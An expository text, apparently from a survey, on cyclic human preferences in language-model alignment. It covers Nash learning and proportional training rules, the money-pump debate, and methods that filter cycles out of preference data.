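Huang and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how much a judge adds when it can represent cyclic preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the original Gemma-2-9B-it had a length-adjusted win rate of 38.4%. Training it using SPPO with a Bradley–Terry judge raised this to 48.8%, and DSPPO with their hybrid judge reached 52.2% in its best round. About three quarters of the total gain came with a judge that cannot represent cycles. The remaining 3.4 points came with both a new judge and a new training schedule. In another test, on Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry judge and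 42.1% with the General Preference Model, so the ability to represent cycles added little there.

Results from other methods also don't show a clear advantage for Nash training. Tsai and colleagues cite AlpacaEval 2.0 scores of 42.6% for INPO and 44.7% for SimPO, a method that assumes transitive preferences, although the two started from different versions of Llama 3 8B. They also cite a test in which a model scored 86.5% by giving the same specially designed answer to every prompt, which shows that the benchmark can reward something other than good answers.

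### Matching the shares of the population

When 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty both produce only the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, argue that a response's probability should instead reflect how many people rank it first.

Pairwise choices limit the share of people who could rank each response first, but don't reveal it. If 55% of people choose C over A, at most 45% can rank A first. Kim and colleagues therefore find each response's lowest win rate against any other response, then divide these rates by their sum to get the policy's probability of giving each response. In the population with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, the lowest win rates are 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C, so the policy's probabilities match the group sizes exactly.

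It can also be wrong. In the earlier example, where the group is split between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A, the policy produces each response a third of the time, even though nobody ranks B first.

The rule also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up 30% of the population can never raise its favorite above 65%. The rule is also monotone, meaning that more votes for an answer never make it less likely, while maximal lotteries are not. In the first example, if A's win rate over B rises from 90% to 100%, the Nash policy produces A less often, 1/8 of the time instead of 1/7, even when training works perfectly.

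A rule that is proportional in this sense must sometimes choose the 49% minority's favorite, so it cannot always choose a response that beats all others when one exists. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the policy from one goal to the other.

They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The second row of the table gives the lowest ratio, among the films, of a film's probability to its share of first choices.

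| Measure | RLHF | Nash learning | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a random film | 77.8% | 77.1% | 59.9% |
| Lowest ratio of probability to first-choice share | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

The proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of its fair share, but greatly lowered the win rate. Differences were smaller for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on GPT-4.1's preferences about writing style. There, the proportional rule's lowest ratio of actual to fair share was 0.50, with a win rate of 84.0%, compared with 0.38 and 84.8% for DPO. GPT-4.1 also classified the answers into groups, which made the ratios less precise.

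### Moving from one response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning prepares for the worst possible rival, which may be too pessimistic a goal for training a language model. They propose starting with a response and repeatedly replacing it with one that people tend to prefer. In one version, the chance of moving from x to y is proportional to

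π_ref(y) × exp(log-odds of y over x).

The chain can also stay at x. After many steps, the probability of being at each response approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting point. These probabilities form the new policy.

If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring y to x are r(y) − r(x), and r(x) cancels when we normalize the probabilities. A single step from any response x then gives the RLHF policy with β = 1.

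Koriyama and Liang also studied preferences that depart only slightly from a single reward. The first step then nearly matches RLHF with each response's average log-odds against the reference policy as its reward. The second step adds the main effect of the cyclic part of the preferences, and later steps change little. They proved that Nash learning with a KL penalty behaves almost the same way, so the choice between these methods makes little difference if people's preferences are nearly transitive.

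When preferences are strongly cyclic, the methods can produce very different policies. The table compares the methods on the population with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Proportional rule | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Markov chain, uniform reference | 40% | 32% | 27% |

The Markov chain's probabilities are close to the group sizes here, but the method does not guarantee this. The uniform reference policy also pulls the probabilities towards one third each.

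## Whether an intransitive preference should be kept or corrected

Nash learning and competing methods take people's choices as given, including any cycles. A developer could instead treat a cycle as a mistake and remove it before training. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, in which a trader can get someone with cyclic preferences to pay to end up with what they started with.

### The money-pump argument

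Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the first version in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells it as a story about a dean who offers a new professor three contracts:

- A: full professor, $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, $5,500 a year
- C: assistant professor, $6,000 a year

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank matters more than $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more than rank. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

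This version fails if the professor knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. The professor would swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would lead to A and a loss of $60. Keeping C after paying only $20 is better, so the professor accepts the first offer and refuses the second, which amounts to an ordinary purchase of a preferred contract.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers:

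1. The professor can pay $20 to keep A, and the dean will make no more offers.
2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge.
3. If the professor refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C at no charge.

The professor reasons backwards. They would take C at the third offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A, and the professor pays as long as A is worth at least $20 more to them than B. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept A for free.

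To conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs six premises:

- Someone who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free.
- Rational people predict their own later choices and take them into account, at least while they have made no irrational choice.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on the options that are still open.
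- The series of offers could really happen.
- If preferences force someone to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

### Objections to the premises

The simplest way to escape a money pump is to refuse to pay for any swap, but someone who would not pay even a cent to swap C for B hardly prefers B to C.

A more serious objection is that the professor could decide at the start to keep A and then stick to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It conflicts with the premise that only the remaining options matter, because the professor turns down C at the third offer to follow an earlier plan.

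Gustafsson replies that the professor still prefers C to A at that point, so refusing C means acting against that preference. If making the plan has changed the preference, the professor's preferences are no longer cyclic, which is the correction the argument supports. The professor might also care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers that irrational, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply. This last reply depends on a contestable view of what people can rationally care about. Someone who thinks that a past decision gives some reason to carry it out can keep the cyclic preferences without losing money.

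Another objection is that an option may change with its alternatives. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would then be cowardly. If "home" and "home out of cowardice" are different options, these preferences are transitive. Gustafsson accepts such distinctions only where a rational person could care about the difference, since otherwise any cycle could be excused by redescribing the options. Labelers may have similar reasons, since a response can look thorough beside a short one and padded beside a concise one. A reward model gives it the same score both times.

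Nobody offers labelers trades like the dean's. Gustafsson answers that a person's rationality should not depend on the situations they happen to face, but also says that the argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. The argument therefore gives developers no direct reason to expect that a model trained on cyclic preferences would serve its users badly.

The argument also rules out only cycles, whereas a single reward requires that people can compare any two responses. Suppose someone cannot rank an apple against an orange, and still cannot when the apple costs a few cents. They might trade the apple for the orange and then pay to get the apple back. But they don't have to make the second trade, so Gustafsson needs further premises to show that such gaps in their preferences are irrational.

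### Cycles that seem reasonable

Some philosophers reject the conclusion because they think certain cycles are reasonable. In a mild example from Gustafsson's book, a person compares coffees with one, two and three lumps of sugar. They cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in both cases they prefer less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and they prefer three.

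Warren Quinn described a more extreme case, the self-torturer, in 1990. A person wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same. Each week the person may turn the device up by one setting for $10,000, but may never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet at setting 1,000 the person would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. Quinn thought these preferences were reasonable, and that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, which is again resolute choice.

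One reply is that the self-torturer could detect the difference between neighbouring settings by comparing each with a more distant one. Gustafsson makes this argument about the coffee. Three lumps taste different from one but not from two, so a person can tell one lump from two by comparing each with three.

Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued in 2006 that the story contradicts itself if no step does perceptible harm. They argued that if each step does a small but perceptible harm, accepting every step relies on treating similar options as equal, and rational people will revise their preferences once they see where this leads. Whether real people do so is an empirical question. The participant in Tversky's experiment who followed such a rule was not sure whether his choices were intransitive.

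In the 1990s, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed spectrum arguments, which do not depend on undetectable differences. They concern which outcomes are better or worse, rather than what someone happens to prefer. A typical version combines three claims:

- For any pain, a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer is worse.
- A series of such steps leads from torture to a mild ache.
- A year of torture is worse than a mild ache, however long the ache lasts.

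If "worse than" is transitive, the first two claims imply that a sufficiently long ache is worse than a year of torture, which contradicts the third. Rachels concluded that transitivity fails.

Some critics instead accept that a long enough ache is worse. Others deny that every step makes things worse. Suppose we measure badness as intensity × days/(days + 1), with intensity running from 0 to 100. One day at intensity 100 scores 50, 10 days at 99 score 90, and 100 days at 98 score 97.0, but 1,000 days at 97 score only 96.9, so the third step doesn't make things worse. An ache of intensity 1 never scores above 1. This ranking is transitive and, as most people would, treats torture as worse than a mild ache of any length. But it also implies that 1,000 days of agony are slightly less bad than 100 days of very slightly worse agony, which defenders of the spectrum argument find hard to believe.

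### Four sources of an observed cycle

Even if some cycles are reasonable, a cycle in preference data may have a different explanation. The table separates four possible sources.

| Source | How researchers could recognize it | What it implies for modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The same person gives different answers when asked again, without any pattern | Use one reward with noise, and collect more labels for each pair |
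| Changing mood or criterion | Answers change together, over time or with the quality being judged | Record the criterion or occasion, and fit a reward for each |
| Disagreement between people | Each person's own answers are transitive | Fit a reward for each person or group, or choose a rule for combining them |
| Settled cyclic preference | The same cycle returns, and the person stands by it after seeing it | Use a preference model that can represent cycles |

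A cycle can have several sources at once. One anonymous label per pair cannot separate them.

The money-pump argument applies only to a settled cyclic preference. If Ana, Ben and Cal voted as a committee on each of the dean's offers, they could also lose $60, even though none of them has cyclic preferences.

The right correction depends on what caused the intransitivity. If the labeler made an error, fixing it restores what they meant. If they judged one pair for accuracy and the next for tone, both answers may be right, and deleting one loses information. If different labelers disagree, deleting votes means deciding whose preferences count.

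### Imposing transitivity while asking

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should align models with explicit principles rather than with observed behavior. It points out that people often choose intransitively, especially among many options, even though they accept transitivity as a principle. On this view, a model that copied these intransitive choices would imitate people's failure to keep track of their choices instead of serving their interests.

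As an example of a better approach, Rodemann and colleagues describe a procedure that Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2022. After each answer, the procedure records every preference that follows by transitivity and never asks about those pairs, so the person answers fewer questions and the final preferences cannot contain a cycle.

But the procedure can also hide a real cycle. One of Tversky's participants usually chose gamble a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. If the procedure compared neighbouring pairs first, four typical answers would give the ranking a, b, c, d, e, and it would never compare a and e. If it compared a and e first, then a and b, b and c, and c and d, the ranking would be e, a, b, c, d. Gamble e would rank last or first depending on the order of the questions.

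Mistakes can also go unnoticed. If 10% of answers are wrong, all four answers are correct only 66% of the time, and the procedure includes no further question that could expose an error. A developer could instead ask about all the pairs, show people any cycle in their answers, and let them choose what to change. That would take more time, but it would correct errors without overruling anyone who stands by a cycle.

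Rodemann and colleagues support their general position with an experiment comparing two ways of sampling text from the language model GPT2-XL. One method scored higher on a predefined measure of coherence and variety, while the other scored higher on a measure of similarity to human writing. Human evaluators chose the first method for coherence 66% of the time and for fluency 59% of the time, in agreement with the predefined measure. The experiment did not involve cycles, and it used people's observed choices to decide which measure was better.

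### Changing how people answer

Developers can also try to make annotators behave as the training method assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with short paths through a simple delivery game whose scoring rules all participants had already learned. A person could judge a path by its partial return (the points collected along the way) or by its regret (how far its decisions fall short of the best ones). The two can disagree, for example when a detour collects a coin but heading for the goal would have been the better decision.

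The researchers tried three interventions:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it. With about 40 people in each group, answers moved significantly towards whichever measure was shown.
- They trained people to calculate one of the measures. With ten people per group, this also worked for both. In a new game, however, the training carried over only for partial return.
- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the effects were small, and only the shift towards partial return was significant.

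A closer fit between people's answers and the assumed model did not always produce a better reward. After people learned to judge by partial return, their answers fitted that model better, but the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to get people to judge by a third measure moved them significantly towards judging by regret instead.

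Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their underlying reward, not the reward itself. They could check this in the game because they had given everyone the scoring rules. There is no such known reward to check against when someone judges poems, and a person whose preferences form a settled cycle has no underlying reward. The experiment did not test whether such methods can turn cyclic preferences into transitive ones, because all its measures give each path a single number.

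### Removing cycles from the data

Other researchers keep the questions unchanged and filter the answers. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen2.5-Max compare pairs of responses from 14 models to the same prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. Their method finds groups of responses connected by cycles, ranks the responses in each group by number of wins, and discards the labels that contradict this ranking. If three responses each win once, it treats them as tied and discards all the labels comparing them.

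Filtering removed about 20% of the labels. Yu and colleagues then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either the full or the filtered data. Training on the filtered data reduced the share of responses in non-transitive groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. These figures are much higher than the cycle rates reported earlier, partly because the measure counts responses instead of triples. It also counts cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, and it records a tie whenever the judge's answer depends on the order of the responses. Removing a random 20% of the labels had little effect, so the gain came from which labels the method removed.

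Agreement with human choices rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four more of roughly 650 questions. Qwen2.5-Max itself produced more cycles, with 68.0% of its responses in non-transitive groups, yet it agreed with people more often, 68.9% of the time. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle.

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the votes of several small judges before removing cycles. To break every cycle, its method, GED, deletes the set of preferences with the least total support. In the earlier example, where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, an exact version of GED would delete the preference for B over C and return the ranking C, A, B.

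Cycles were common even with a strong judge. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, at least one cycle appeared for 64% of the coding problems and 38% of the maths problems. But ten answers contain 120 triples, so a cycle rate of 1% per triple would produce more than one cycle per problem on average.

Removing cycles raised the score of the selected answers from 69.3% to 70.7% on coding problems and from 74.3% to 75.6% on a set of maths problems. The cycles here were probably noise, because programs and maths answers are either correct or incorrect.

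In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept 26 million of 40 million comparisons. They checked labels against reward models, language-model judges and a smaller set of human-verified labels, rather than searching for cycles. These checks can still catch cycles, because a single reward function must contradict at least one label in each cycle.

The best model trained on the filtered data averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised this to 88.6%, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. The researchers also tested ways of checking labels by hand. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines, search engines and other AI tools improved it by 3.2 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from annotators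 being better informed, which lets them fix factual errors without assuming that preferences are transitive.

### Whether better scores show that the cycles were noise

On most of the tests, a method scores no higher for representing a real cycle. Hu and colleagues proved that their method recovers the true preferences with high probability if it combines enough judges. But the theorem assumes that the true preferences contain no cycle and that each judge reverses each preference less than half the time. If a majority really preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, adding judges would make the cycle clearer, and the method would still delete part of it.

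Their test on open-ended questions makes a similar assumption. Removing cycles raised the correlation with the AlpacaEval benchmark's ranking of 30 models from 0.71 to 0.73. That ranking has no cycles, so a method cannot score better by keeping one. When they used GED to select training data for Llama-2-7B, they scored the results with a reward model, which gives each response one number and so also rules out cycles. The average score rose from 65.1 to 67.2. Selecting the longest responses raised it to 66.7, about three quarters of the gain, without using a judge.

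A more informative test would be to ask the same people the deleted questions again. Suppose their true ranking is A, B, C, and they make errors 20% of the time on each pair. A model trained on the filtered data would then correctly predict 80% of the new answers for every pair. But if people have a stable cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A 90% of the time each, that model would be right 90% of the time on two pairs and 10% on the third, for an average of about 63%. A model that kept the cycle could be right 90% of the time on all three.

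### When filtering removes disagreement

Filtering can also erase real differences between people. Suppose Ana ranks three options A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A method that deletes the weakest preference has no reason to choose one over another, because all three majorities are the same size. Deleting the preference for C over A leaves Ana's ranking, deleting A over B leaves Ben's, and deleting B over C leaves Cal's. A seemingly technical correction would therefore adopt one annotator's entire ranking and ignore the other two.

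A filter that checks labels against a reward model can erase genuine disagreement even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60 people prefer A, 40 prefer B, and nobody labeled by mistake. A Bradley–Terry reward can match that split. But if a developer discards or reverses the 40 votes that disagree with the reward, the resulting data will show unanimous support for A.

Yu et al. and Hu et al. filtered only language models' judgments, so their results do not show how much human disagreement such methods would remove. Liu et al. recorded how controversial each comparison was, which could help developers treat disputed labels differently from wrong ones, but their benchmark scores do not show whether the filter preserved minority views.

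### Whether choices reveal values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions an assumption that both sides of this debate often share, that preferences are basic facts about people. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may conflict in ways that no single scale can capture. Someone who hesitates between a frank answer and a kind one may have no underlying score for either, and forcing them to choose will not create one.

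Armstrong and Mindermann showed that there are limits to inferring values from behavior. Someone who chooses A over B may value A more, or may value B more and have chosen badly. Even favoring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as the theory that people always act against their own values. Choice data can likewise show that a preference cycle is stable, but calling the cycle a mistake requires a further standard, such as the person's own judgment after reflection.

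Zhi-Xuan et al. and Rodemann et al. agree that developers should not simply copy observed choices, but they disagree about what should replace them. Rodemann et al. treat transitivity as a principle that most people would accept. Zhi-Xuan et al. argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, the standard that Gustafsson's premises support, and that meeting that standard would not make an agent's preferences acceptable. For example, a person could have transitive preferences for cruel responses.

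"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. A developer could then ask whether a response is accurate or respectful, instead of only which response someone prefers. This would separate some of the criteria that produce cycles when labelers mix them. Disagreement about how to weigh the criteria would remain, and if the people affected settled it by majority vote, the result could also be a Condorcet cycle.
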